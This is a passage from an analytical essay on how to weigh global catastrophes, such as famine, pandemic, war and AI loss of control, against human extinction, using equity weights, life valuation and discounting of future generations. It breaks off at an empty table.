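An export ban reverses which country loses most, even though harvests are the same with or without it. The exporter could probably avoid hunger altogether by feeding less grain to animals.

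Almost everything that people in rich countries buy besides food depends on electricity, so they could lose a larger share of their total consumption even if starvation killed more people in poor countries. A single ξ estimated from dollar losses would miss those deaths, so a calculation for this kind of disaster needs a separate estimate of deaths in each income group.

### Would AI make wars worse in poor countries?

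Abungu and colleagues argue that highly capable AI would make armed conflict far more damaging in the Global South. Autonomous weapons put fewer of the attacker's own soldiers at risk, which makes it politically easier to start a war. They could also let small groups mount large attacks, and AI might help an armed group attack infrastructure or develop a biological weapon. An error in one automated system could set off a rapid series of strikes and counterstrikes.

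Abungu and colleagues argue that a lack of expertise and computing power may not keep such weapons out of poor countries, because foreign governments often arm the sides they favour. They cite accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates supplied weapons and drones in Sudan. Fighters can also adapt commercial drones or buy smuggled ones, and prices will probably fall.

The evidence for this argument shows that poor countries are exposed to war, but it does not measure what AI would add. Africa had about 31 conflicts involving states in 2020 and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. The claim that AI would make wars "far more damaging" is based on these facts, the military uses of AI described earlier, and expert prediction and reasoning. It is not backed by a model or a comparison of similar wars with and without AI. AI could also help a government defend itself or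 end a war sooner. The argument is a good reason to include war in a list of AI catastrophes, but it can't be used to estimate a loss share.

Most wars in poor countries are also too small to count as global catastrophes, however terrible for the people in them. A war between major economies could do global damage through trade. The series of scenarios that includes the payments attack also includes a geopolitical conflict that disrupts shipping and supply chains and costs $14.5 trillion over five years. To apply equity weights, one would have to divide that total among countries.

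Such totals also leave out most of the harm war does to people, because they measure only lost GDP. The pandemic scenario from Lloyd's (2024) likewise counts deaths only through lost output. Its estimated loss is $13.6 trillion on average and $41.7 trillion in the extreme case, or 6.4% of world GDP over five years.

### Deaths that follow lost income

An economic collapse can kill people even if nobody attacks them and the harvest is normal. Infants in poor countries are especially vulnerable. *How Many More Infants Are Likely to Die in Africa* (Friedman and Schady, 2009) estimates the additional deaths from the 2008 financial crisis.

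Friedman and Schady used surveys covering 639,000 births, in which 264,000 women in 30 African countries reported when their children were born and whether any had died. They removed each country's long-term trend and compared infant deaths in years when GDP per person was above and below it. They also compared children of the same mother born in better and worse years, in case different kinds of women have children during a recession. The results were similar.

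When GDP per person is 1% lower, between 0.34 and 0.62 more infants die per 1,000 births. The average is about 107 deaths per 1,000. These rates imply 30,000–50,000 extra infant deaths from the growth that Africa was expected to lose in 2009. The journal version, *How many infants likely died in Africa* (2013), gives 28,000–50,000.

Most of the additional deaths are among girls. A 1% fall in GDP is associated with 0.62 more deaths per 1,000 girls and 0.33 more per 1,000 boys. In the deepest slumps, each further 1% fall is associated with 2.14 more deaths per 1,000 girls and no clear change for boys. Families may protect sons first when money runs out. Friedman and Schady found no significant change in the ratio of boys to girls at birth when they examined whether fewer weak boys are born in bad years.

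These figures are much lower than an earlier estimate. The World Bank's *A sub-prime crisis in the U.S. and infant deaths in Africa* calculated that a typical African slowdown raises infant deaths by 28 per 1,000 births, or more than 700,000 a year. At Friedman and Schady's rates, income would have to fall at least 36% below trend to cause that many deaths, but Africa's expected growth in 2009 had dropped by only about two percentage points.

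Infant mortality rises during recessions in India and sub-Saharan Africa but falls in developed countries such as the United States, according to the World Bank's *Infant mortality rates in Africa will increase by 30,000-50,000*. The same percentage loss of income can therefore kill children in one country and not in another. Protecting food supplies and essential health services can prevent some of these deaths, according to the World Bank's *Economic Crises Taking a Toll on Children* (2010).

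In disaster A, for example, 2 billion poor people lose 40% of their consumption. If they have 60 million births a year and GDP also falls by 40%, Friedman and Schady's main rates imply about 1 to 2 million additional infant deaths in a year. Their rate for girls in the deepest slumps implies more than 3 million deaths among infant girls alone. A 40% fall is far outside the range of their data, where a typical deviation from trend is 3.4%, so these estimates show only that the deaths could be too many to leave out. The estimates also exclude deaths among older children and adults.

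### Deaths and poverty during Covid-19

The Covid-19 pandemic killed people and made others poor in the same year, and the two kinds of harm fell on different countries. Ferreira, Sterck and colleagues (2021), in *Death and Destitution*, compared them by counting years of life lost and additional years spent in poverty. They write the total welfare loss as

m × life-years lost + poverty-years,

where m is the number of years in poverty that are as bad as losing one year of life. A person who would accept five years of poverty in exchange for one more year of life has an m of 5.

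For deaths, the researchers multiplied the number of deaths at each age by the remaining life expectancy at that age. Most countries did not publish deaths by age, so they applied death rates for infected people in France to rich countries and rates from China to the rest. For poverty, they compared growth forecasts from January 2020, before the pandemic had spread, with forecasts from October. They then calculated how many more people would fall below $1.90 a day, assuming each stayed there for one year.

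By mid-December 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic had caused the loss of 19.3 million years of life and added 121 million poverty-years across 145 countries. India accounted for 74 million of the poverty-years. Low-income countries had 2,568 additional poverty-years per 100,000 people, compared with 28.5 in high-income countries. Years of life lost per person, however, rose steeply with national income. Rich countries have more old people, who were much more likely to die of the disease.

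Which countries suffered more therefore depends on m. Poorer countries bore the greater loss on average when Ferreira and colleagues set m at 5, but richer countries did when they set it at 20. Their early surveys in the United States, Britain and South Africa suggested an m of about 2.6, which would give poverty more weight. If the poverty line is set higher in richer countries, added poverty is no longer linked to national income, and richer countries bear the greater loss.

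The ratio of poverty-years to lost life-years also fell during 2020. *Lives and livelihoods* (Decerf, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) counted 68 million poverty-years and 4.3 million lost life-years by early June, or about 16 to 1. By December the ratio was about 6 to 1, because many more people had died.

The death and poverty figures are both uncertain. Official counts missed many deaths in poorer countries, and Burundi's reported deaths imply a loss of only 14 years of life nationwide. The World Health Organization later estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about four-fifths of them in middle-income countries, compared with 5.4 million reported deaths worldwide. For poverty, *How many people is the COVID-19 pandemic pushing into poverty?* cites a study whose scenarios range from 77 million to 390 million people. The contrast between rich and poor countries is probably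 real, but weaker than official death counts suggest.

Counting poverty-years also ignores some losses that equity weighting includes. Someone whose income falls from $60,000 to $30,000 a year adds nothing to the total, nor does someone already below the poverty line who becomes poorer. Equity weighting counts both losses and gives particular weight to the second.

### Recording starvation as a death or as lost consumption

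A person who starves to death appears in economic data as someone whose consumption fell almost to zero and in health data as a death, so adding the two losses together counts the same harm twice.

Let c be the person's normal consumption and c′ the amount left after the disaster, which is too little to survive on. If being dead has a utility of zero, death costs the person u(c) for each year of life lost. For the first year, this can be split into two parts:

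u(c) = [u(c) − u(c′)] + u(c′).

The bracket is the harm from the fall in consumption, and the last term is the value of the life that remained. Recording the bracket as a consumption loss and then adding all of u(c) for the death counts the bracket twice. This error can be very large because these utility functions have no lower bound.

Suppose a famine strikes 1,000 people who each live on $2,000 a year. For one year, 950 of them have only $1,500 each, while the other 50 have $100 each and die. Each person who dies would have lived another 40 years, and each year of life is worth three years' consumption, roughly the value found earlier for this income under logarithmic utility. The table uses that value for both levels of η and measures losses in years of consumption at $2,000.

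| | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors' lost consumption | 273 | 317 |
| The 50 who starve, recorded as lost consumption | 150 | 950 |
| The 50 who starve, recorded as deaths | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Correct total (survivors' losses plus deaths) | 6,273 | 6,317 |
| Total with the 50 counted twice | 6,423 | 7,267 |

Double counting adds 2% to the total with η = 1 and 15% with η = 2. If the 50 people had been left with $10 instead of $100, double counting would make the total with η = 2 about 2.6 times too high, even though they die in either case.

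Leaving out the deaths is a worse mistake in this example. With η = 1, counting the famine only as one year of lost consumption gives 423, about a fifteenth of the correct total, because it omits the 39 years that would have followed.

A calculation can avoid both errors by setting a minimum level of consumption for survival. It should count people who fall below that level as deaths and apply equity weights only to the losses of people above it. The weight of those deaths relative to extinction depends on the value of a life-year in each income group.

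If 10 of a country's 100 people die and everyone else keeps the same income, national consumption falls by 10% although no survivor is poorer. Recording both the ten deaths and a 10% consumption loss counts the dead twice, so the loss share should compare survivors' consumption with what those same people consumed before the catastrophe.

Excess deaths include people who died because they became poor, as Ferreira and colleagues note, so adding a separate estimate of deaths from lost income would count some deaths twice. But counting both an infant's death and the surviving parents' lost consumption is correct, because those are losses to different people.

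## How a weighted catastrophe compares with extinction

Equity weights show how much worse one disaster is than another, but comparing either with extinction also requires a price for everyone's death. Researchers have set that price in very different ways, and some of their methods assign a higher cost to a survivable disaster than to extinction.

### A price for extinction in plain dollars

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimated the economic damage in 12 published scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. They valued extinction, the outcome in four scenarios, at $543.5 trillion, the average of two figures. One is the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, all of which would be lost if nobody were left. The other is $600 trillion, an estimate by the American judge Richard Posner in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*.

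The other eight scenarios leave humanity alive. In one, people shut down a runaway system of automated production and suffer decades of economic disruption. Stix and colleagues estimate this scenario's cost from the Great Depression, when world output fell by about 15% between 1929 and 1932. The same percentage of today's output is $16.7 trillion. They price a conflict between the United States and China at $5.5 trillion and a pandemic that kills 25–35% of humanity at $120 trillion.

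These figures make a new depression about 3% as bad as extinction, but they compare one year's lost output ($16.7 trillion) with an estimate meant to cover everything that extinction destroys ($543.5 trillion). If output stayed 15% lower, the accumulated loss would exceed $543.5 trillion after 33 years, even though everyone had survived. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their depression figure is extremely conservative because the scenario lasts for decades.

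Setting the cost of extinction equal to world wealth counts property but not the people who own it. If wealth in the three-group world were divided like consumption, the poorest 2 billion people would account for only 4% of that cost.

Posner's $600 trillion includes the value of lives. According to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of Posner's book, Posner took 6 billion deaths, doubled the number to allow for people who would never be born, and valued each life at $50,000. That figure is so low because Posner divides the usual value of a life by about a hundred when the risk of death is smaller than one in a million.

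An asteroid big enough to kill everyone is unlikely enough for Posner to apply this reduction. A smaller one that would kill 1.5 billion people is more likely and does not qualify, so he values those lives at $2 million each, or $3 quadrillion in total. His estimate for the loss of a quarter of humanity is therefore five times his estimate for extinction. At a talk covered by the magazine Reason, he put the cost of a biological attack that kills 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, which is also more than his estimate for extinction.

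Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for the reduction persuasive. People already pay less to avoid a smaller risk, so lowering the value of a life as well would count the small probability twice. Without the reduction, Posner's price for extinction would be about a hundred times higher.

To sort scenarios by rough severity, Stix and colleagues plot their economic impact on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, where the depression scores about 90 and extinction about 100. This scale can separate a local accident from a global disaster, but it can't show how much more a society should pay to prevent one global disaster than another. It also gives the depression the same score whether the loss falls on rich people or poor ones. Stix and colleagues concede that economic impact "may not be the perfect proxy" and suggest that later work could measure harm to health or well-being instead.

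### Lost consumption and lost lives

Martin and Pindyck's *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020) provides a better way to compare deaths with lost income. It models one kind of disaster that lowers everyone's consumption and another that kills some people but leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged.

They begin with the value of a statistical life. Most estimates are between 3 and 10 times a person's lifetime consumption, with an average of about 7. Call this multiple s. Martin and Pindyck then calculate how far a living person's consumption would have to fall to do as much harm as death. The person would be left with the fraction

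ε = [1 + s(η − 1)]^(1/(1−η))

of normal consumption. With s = 7 and η = 2, ε is one-eighth, so dying is as bad as losing 88% of one's consumption.

The same method works for a whole society. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 5% of the people in Europe and the United States. With η = 2, a pandemic that kills 5% of people does as much harm as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption, and one that kills 10% does as much harm as a 41% fall.

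For small disasters, deaths are much worse than an equal percentage loss of consumption. Killing 10% of people is 6.3 times as bad as taking 10% of everyone's consumption. With η = 2, this ratio is s × (1 − φ) for a disaster of size φ, so it shrinks as disasters get larger. When φ is above 86%, taking that share of everyone's consumption counts as worse than killing that share of the population.

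The value of a statistical life applies to small risks. The amount someone would pay to escape certain death is much lower, because nobody can pay more than they have. Martin and Pindyck cite a study that put the first at about $8.4 million and the second at $447,000. The value of a statistical life is appropriate for AI policy if the decision is whether to accept or remove a small probability of extinction.

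Martin and Pindyck assume that everyone consumes the same amount before the disaster. In their model the loss from a death grows with the person's wealth, which they say would be a problem for comparisons between countries. A comparison that includes rich and poor countries therefore needs an explicit rule for valuing lives at different incomes.

### The extinction equivalent

The extinction equivalent, κ, is the welfare loss from a catastrophe divided by the welfare loss from extinction:

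κ = weighted loss from the catastrophe / weighted loss from extinction.

A κ of 0.05 means the catastrophe is one-twentieth as bad as extinction. The illustrative calculations below assume that survivors never regain what they lost, so the ratio is the same every year. Recovery would lower κ, and counting future people would change it too.

Suppose a year of life is worth five years of the person's own consumption, a round figure between the three found earlier for someone on $2,000 and the six that Jones uses for Americans. Extinction in the three-group world then costs $520 trillion for each year of life that humanity loses, which is five times yearly consumption of $104 trillion.

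The estimated value of a loss can exceed everything the world consumes because the price comes from what people would pay to avoid small risks. That price implies that people would give up 0.5% of a year's consumption, or $520 billion, to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing that year of life. Scaling up to certain loss values the year at $520 trillion, but this does not mean people could ever pay that much.

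Without weights, disasters A, B and C each cost $15.6 trillion a year, so each has a κ of 15.6 / 520 = 0.030. This is close to the 3% from Apollo's figures only by coincidence, because Apollo's $543.5 trillion is meant to cover extinction as a whole, while the $520 trillion covers one year. Over 40 years of remaining life, the same assumptions would give $20.8 quadrillion, about 38 times Apollo's figure.

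Weighting with η = 1 and correcting for large losses gives a κ of 0.056 for A, 0.033 for B and 0.019 for C. Only the disasters' totals have changed. Extinction still costs $520 trillion, because a life valued in proportion to income and a weight inversely proportional to income cancel each other:

5 × c_i × (c̄ / c_i) = 5 × c̄ = $65,000.

A year of anyone's life therefore counts as $65,000, whether the person lives on $2,000 or $60,000. As a result, κ is the average of −ln(1 − d) across all people, divided by five, so calculating it requires only each group's population and loss share.

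Since every life counts equally, κ also gives the number of deaths that would be as bad as the lost consumption. A permanent loss like disaster A is as bad as the deaths of about 450 million people spread evenly across ages, compared with 260 million for B and about 150 million for C. Readers who find these numbers too high or too low have a reason to question the value of five.

Doubling that value halves κ. Across the range of 3 to 10 that Martin and Pindyck report, A's κ falls from 0.093 to 0.028. Letting the value vary with income has less effect. A logarithmic utility function that gives Americans a value of 6 implies 6.4 for the rich group, 4.4 for the middle group and 3.0 for the poor group. The average is 4.3, and κ becomes 0.065 for A, 0.038 for B and 0.022 for C.

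### Two ways to value lives when η = 2

With η = 2, the weights and life values no longer cancel. Suppose a year of life is still worth five times the person's consumption and gets the usual weight. It then counts as $14,000 for a rich person, $106,000 for someone in the middle group and $422,500 for a poor person. The poor person's life counts 30 times as much as the rich person's, and extinction costs $1,387 trillion a year.

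Few people would defend that ratio. The alternative is to value every life equally and apply no equity weights to deaths, as the American guidance described earlier did. With a year of life valued at five times world-average consumption, or $65,000, extinction again costs $520 trillion.

| Weights and life values | Yearly cost of extinction | κ for A | κ for B | κ for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | $520 trillion | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
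| η = 1, small-loss formula | $520 trillion | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.018 |
| η = 1, corrected for large losses | $520 trillion | 0.056 | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| η = 2, life at five times own income, small-loss formula | $1,387 trillion | 0.064 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| η = 2, life at five times own income, corrected | $1,387 trillion | 0.100 | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| η = 2, equal lives, small-loss formula | $520 trillion | 0.171 | 0.080 | 0.035 |
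| η = 2, equal lives, corrected | $520 trillion | 0.268 | 0.094 | 0.037 |

Equal values raise every κ in the η = 2 rows by a factor of 2.7 because they lower the cost of extinction, while the survivors' losses keep their high weights. A rule meant to protect poor people's lives therefore makes extinction look less bad relative to their lost income. The ranking of the three disasters stays the same because they share a denominator.

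κ also depends on the dollar value assigned to a year of life when all lives are valued equally. If every year were valued at $300,000, as the rich group values its own, extinction would cost $2,400 trillion, and Disaster A's κ under the small-loss formula would fall from 0.171 to 0.037.

### The 1995 dispute over the value of lives in poor countries

Many researchers prefer to value lives equally because of what happened when economists valued them unequally. In 1995, economists were preparing a chapter on the social costs of global warming for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They based the value of a life on what people in each country were willing and able to pay to avoid risks of death. A life was therefore valued at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones.

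The journalist Fred Pearce (1995), in *Global row over value of human life*, described what followed. The Indian environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to colleagues around the world that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory". In July, at a meeting in Geneva, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed a summary of the work. They wanted a single value for all lives, preferably the higher one. Opposition also came from Britain, where The Independent reported that Crispin Tickell, an adviser to the prime minister, called the calculations "ludicrous".

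David Pearce, one of the economists who wrote the chapter, refused to revise it. He argued that a common value could be legitimate but was not what the IPCC had asked for, and that there was no scientific basis for giving everyone the higher value. He also said that using an average value would hardly change the overall conclusions.

Critics thought the choice could decide climate policy. The campaigner Aubrey Meyer calculated that the chapter put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5–2% of world output, while preventing it would cost more than 2%. Low values for lives in poor countries could therefore make inaction look cheaper. Meyer also objected that the economists valued future lives as if poor countries would stay poor, although in other IPCC projections those countries grew richer and emitted more.

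Times Higher Education later reported that a revised summary contradicted David Pearce by stating that the economists would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had valued all lives equally.

The effect of an average value on the total depends on who dies. In the three-group world, a million deaths among the poor would count 6.5 times as much at the average value as at the poor group's own value. Extinction kills everyone, so its unweighted cost is $520 trillion either way. The choice of value therefore matters more for the numerator of κ, because a survivable catastrophe may kill mostly poor people.

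The dispute delayed the report by six months, according to *How much is a life worth?* on the blog Global Dashboard. The IPCC's *The Use of Average Damages*, part of its next assessment, returned to the subject, despite the blog's claim that nobody has dared to raise it in an IPCC assessment since. It observed that many analysts find unequal values unacceptable in international policy and explained how to apply one average value to all countries. It added that doing so is equivalent to using income weights with an elasticity of one, which is the same cancellation that gives every year of life a value of $65,000 when η = 1.

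The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes that earlier advice as recommending uniform weights based on world-average income, so that studies treat all human beings as equal. Someone who accepts both that lives count equally and that values should be based on willingness to pay therefore has a reason to choose η = 1.

Actual willingness to pay rises less than proportionally with income. Martin and Pindyck cite estimates that the value of a life rises by only 0.5–0.6% when income rises by 1%. With a thirtyfold gap in income, a rich person's life would be worth about five to eight times as much as a poor person's, rather than 30 times. Weights with η = 1 would then more than offset the difference in value, so the poor person's life would count for more. Valuing lives equally is easier to defend as an ethical rule than as a measurement of what people would pay.

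### When survival counts as worse than death

A weighted loss can exceed the cost of extinction even though everyone survives. Suppose a collapse permanently cuts consumption by 50% for the rich group, 70% for the middle group and 90% for the poor group, leaving them with $30,000, $2,400 and $200 a year.

With η = 2, equal lives and the correction for large losses, a survivor's loss in years of world-average consumption is

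(c̄ / c_i) × d_i / (1 − d_i).

This gives a loss of 0.2 for a rich person, 3.8 for someone in the middle group and 58.5 for a poor person. Death counts as a loss of 5, so each poor survivor's loss equals nearly 12 deaths. The average loss is 17.0, which gives the collapse a κ of 3.4, and a planner who took that figure literally would prefer extinction.

The failure occurs because the harm from lost consumption has no upper limit, while the harm from death is fixed. The poor group accounts for 86% of the total for this collapse. Valuing each life at five times the person's own income does not solve the problem, because κ is still 1.3. With η = 1, κ is 0.28.

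Survival counts as worse than death when consumption falls below the level at which a survivor's loss equals the loss from that person's death. The table shows that level for each group.

| Group | Consumption before the catastrophe | Level with η = 1 | Level with η = 2, life at five times own income | Level with η = 2, equal lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $60,000 | $404 | $10,000 | $2,490 |
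| Middle | $8,000 | $54 | $1,333 | $1,960 |
| Poor | $2,000 | $13 | $333 | $1,130 |

Both sets of levels for η = 2 are hard to believe. If a life is worth five times the person's own income, a rich person who falls to $9,000 counts as worse off than dead, yet 5 billion people live on $8,000. If all lives are valued equally, the same is true of a rich person left with $2,400, yet 2 billion people live on $2,000. Martin and Pindyck themselves say that living on a quarter of normal consumption is far preferable to death for most people.

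Using equal lives with η = 2 also distorts the valuation of disasters well short of collapse. The poor group's critical loss is only 43%, and the group loses 40% in disaster A, so each poor survivor's loss counts as 87% of a death. These survivors' losses account for most of A's κ of 0.268. If every group lost the same percentage, a 65% loss would count as equal to extinction.

With η = 1, someone has to lose 99.3% of their consumption before survival counts as worse than death. For the poor and middle groups, that leaves too little to live on, so the formula goes wrong mainly in cases where the person would in fact have died.

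The negative life values described earlier are a different failure, caused by taking the value of life directly from a bounded utility function. With γ = 2, Jones's calibration to American data gives u = 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to the American level. Utility is negative below one-seventh of that level, or about $5,700 a year. In the three-group world, utility is 6.3 for a rich person, 2 for someone in the middle group and −13 for a poor person, so the total is negative and extinction would count as an improvement. Córdoba and Ripoll (2013), in *Beyond Expected Utility in the Economics of Health and Longevity*, find the same problem in other models fitted to the value of life in rich countries. One well-known model put the threshold at just under a dollar a day, which still implied that more than a billion people did not value being alive. Wage data contradict this, implying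 that Indian factory workers who earned $778 a year valued a statistical life at about $1 million.

### Keeping κ below one

The subsistence floor, which is the minimum consumption needed to survive, prevents the worst errors here as well as double counting. With the floor at $500 a year, the collapse above kills the 2 billion poor people who would have had $200. Each death counts as a loss of 5, and the other groups' losses stay the same.

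| Treatment of the collapse | κ with η = 1 | κ with η = 2, equal lives |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone survives, whatever they have left | 0.28 | 3.40 |
| People below the floor die | 0.42 | 0.73 |

The floor raises κ when η = 1, because the original calculation treated people with almost nothing to eat as survivors. It lowers κ when η = 2 by replacing 58.5 with 5. The two values of η then give results that differ by a factor of less than two, instead of twelve. In a very deep collapse, much of the apparent disagreement about inequality aversion is about how to treat people who could not survive.

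Martin and Pindyck considered measuring utility from a minimum level of consumption but saw no obvious way to set one. They also needed to distinguish falling to the minimum from falling below it. Counting people below the minimum as dead makes that distinction but leaves the level uncertain. In this example, any minimum between $200 and $2,000 gives the same result. A minimum above $2,000 would count the poor group as dead before the catastrophe began.

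A floor does not guarantee that κ stays below one. With η = 2 and equal lives, someone in the middle group who is left with $1,900 is far above a $500 floor but still counts as worse off than dead. The calculation therefore also needs a cap, so that no survivor's loss counts for more than that person's death would. With η = 1 and a $500 floor, the cap has no effect in any of the three groups.

Equal life values solve the problem of negative lives by replacing the value implied by the utility function with one that is positive for everyone. But with η = 2 they make the poor group's critical loss much smaller, as the table of levels shows, so the floor and the cap are even more necessary.

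Córdoba and Ripoll propose changing the model of preferences instead. The standard model uses one parameter both for how much people dislike changes in consumption over time and for how much they dislike the risk of dying. Córdoba and Ripoll use separate parameters, which makes life worth living at every income in their model. They estimate the value of a life at $26,000 in Zimbabwe and $7.4 million in Luxembourg. This is 153 times yearly income in Zimbabwe and 105 times in Luxembourg, but the gap in dollars is nearly 300 to 1, far wider than the one that governments rejected in 1995. Their model removes the negative values, but people using it must still make an ethical decision about whether to use unequal ones.

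Where evidence on deaths exists, it should replace the floor, because people can die in a catastrophe without first losing their income. If a catastrophe kills the same share m of every group, and every life has the same value, then

κ = m + (1 − m) × (survivors' average loss / 5),

where the survivors' loss leaves out anyone recorded as dead, to avoid double counting. If disaster A also killed 5% of every group, its κ with η = 1 would rise from 0.056 to 0.103. At that point deaths account for almost half of the harm.

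In the most severe catastrophes short of extinction, deaths account for most of κ. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. In the three-group world, 5 billion deaths alone would give a κ of 0.63. Even if every survivor then lost 40% of their consumption, κ with η = 1 would rise only to 0.66, so equity weights could hardly change the comparison with extinction.

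## Recovery time and future generations

Disaster A's extinction equivalent of 0.056 assumes that survivors never regain what they lost, and it counts extinction as a loss only to people alive today. If survivors recover within a decade, the disaster looks much smaller beside extinction, and smaller still if future generations count too. If a catastrophe lasts T years, and extinction would remove H years of human life at today's population, then

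κ = κ_permanent × T / H.

Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average. If disaster A lasts 10 of those years, κ is 0.056 × 10 / 40 = 0.014. If humanity would otherwise have continued for 1,000 years at today's population, κ falls to about 0.0006. Equity weighting with η = 1 still makes A 1.7 times as bad as B and 2.9 times as bad as C, but it now multiplies a very small number.

A permanent loss keeps its κ of 0.056 however long the future is, because it recurs in every year that extinction would have removed. The valuation therefore depends heavily on what counts as recovery. Suppose incomes would have grown by 2% a year, but after ten bad years they return to their old level and resume growing at that rate. People remain ten years behind, about 18% poorer than they would have been. With η = 1, that gap alone has a κ of about 0.04 at first, and this κ falls only slowly as rising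 incomes make a year of life worth more.

Recovery can also be unequal. If disaster A lasts 3 years for the rich group, 10 for the middle group and 20 for the poor group, κ over the 40 years rises from 0.014 to 0.020, and the poor group's share of the weighted loss rises from 46% to 64%.

### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument for including future generations comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people believe the opposite.

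Extinction would be such a great loss because so much of human history may lie ahead. Civilisation began a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Utilitarians would object to losing the happiness of future people. Parfit added that people who care little about the sum of happiness could also see extinction as a great loss, because it would end progress in science, the arts and justice.

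The extinction equivalent can express the same comparison. A war that kills 99% of the people in the three-group world leaves 80 million. If their numbers grow by 1% a year, they return to 8 billion after about 460 years, and the shortfall along the way equals about 360 years of life at today's population. Leaving out survivors' lost income, κ is then:

- 0.99 if only people alive at the time of the war count
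- 0.36 if humanity would otherwise have lasted 1,000 years
- 0.00036 if it would have lasted a million years

Parfit's ranking requires a κ below 0.5, which on these assumptions means a future of more than about 730 years.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of the comparison to the public, with 80% dying in the smaller catastrophe. They asked only people who had ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst whether the smaller catastrophe differed more from no catastrophe or from extinction. Only 23% of this group in Britain and 19% in the United States answered extinction. The rest in effect gave the smaller catastrophe a κ of at least 0.5.

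In Britain, the share agreeing with Parfit rose to 50% when the survey question mentioned the long-term consequences, and to 77% when it described a long and extremely good future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths. Many respondents seem not to have considered the value of future generations, so the survey is weak evidence that the public rejects it.

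### People who might never exist

One reply to Parfit is that extinction deprives only the people it kills of a future, because people who are never born do not exist to miss anything. On this view, H stays at about 40 years, and κ for ten years of disaster A stays at 0.014.

Applied strictly, the same view also excludes some of the catastrophe's losses. A global disaster changes who meets and when they have children, so most people born long afterwards would not have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, the disaster has not made them worse off than they would have been, even if it leaves them poor. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. He thought there must be some moral objection to policies that impoverish later generations, but admitted he had not found the principle that explains it.

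Another possibility is to judge outcomes by average well-being. Losing future generations then matters only if their lives would have been better than the average of those already lived. Parfit found the average view implausible. McMahan (1986), writing about nuclear deterrence, defended the opposite position, that ensuring the existence of future generations is of the utmost moral importance.

In a small American survey reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 69% of respondents said that extinction within a century would be bad and 25% said it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons people endorsed most strongly included the loss of human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. Many people therefore seem to value more than the lives of those now alive, but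 the survey does not show how much weight to give each future century.

### Discounting and continuing danger

Economists usually give later years less weight. If the weight falls by a rate δ each year, a disaster that starts now and lasts T years has

κ = κ_permanent × (1 − e^(−δT)).

The effective length of the future is about 1/δ years. The table applies this to ten years of disaster A.

| Discount rate | Effective length of the future | κ |
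|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 years | 0.015 |
| 1% | 100 years | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.0006 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 0.00006 |

A discount rate of 3% a year gives almost the same result as counting only people now alive. Many philosophers object to such a rate because it treats a death as less bad merely because it happens later. A better reason to discount the future is that humanity may not survive to see it. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of climate economics, used 0.1% a year for this reason, which matches the 1,000-year illustration.

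The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think extinction is likely should value the future less than they usually do. Suppose every century is equally valuable and humanity faces the same extinction risk, r, in each. The expected length of the future is then

(1 − r) / r centuries.

A risk of 20% per century gives only four centuries, while a risk of 0.1% gives nearly a thousand.

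Suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk, r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth this century plus the expected future after it, which comes to 1/r centuries, so the gain is f × r × 1/r = f centuries. Removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life, and halving it is worth half a century whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%.

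Thorstad tests whether more generous assumptions change this result. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half as much as the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and 50 times as much when it is 0.2%. If value doesn't grow and the risk is 20% per century, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths as much as the present century.

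Prevention becomes enormously valuable if we assume the danger will soon pass. If the 20% risk per century lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. The same reduction is worth a tenth of a century if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, because humanity will probably die out before it ends.

Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will end the danger, but leaves out the argument that AI could end it. A commenter on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper objected that this argument is the main reason people expect the danger to pass. Another replied that if AI permanently halved a 20% risk per century, the expected future would grow only from four centuries to nine.

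*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, questions whether the risk is constant. An asteroid can strike in any century, but humanity may face the danger from the arrival of superintelligent AI only once. The reply also suggests a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, which the writer calls a personal judgement. Even a small chance of this can dominate the average. With a 95% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century and a 5% chance that it is only 0.01%, the expected future is about 500 centuries, compared with four if the risk were certain to stay at 20%.

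Thorstad's argument limits how small κ becomes, but it doesn't restore the original figure. If the expected future is four centuries, κ for ten years of disaster A is about 0.0014. That is more than twice its value for a 1,000-year future and a tenth of its value based only on people now alive.

### The chance that humanity never recovers

So far the calculations treat recovery as certain. Let q be the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction or permanent collapse. Then

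κ = q + (1 − q) × temporary loss,

where the temporary loss is the κ of a catastrophe that ends in recovery. The table uses η = 1, a ten-year disaster and the correction for large losses.

| Treatment | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
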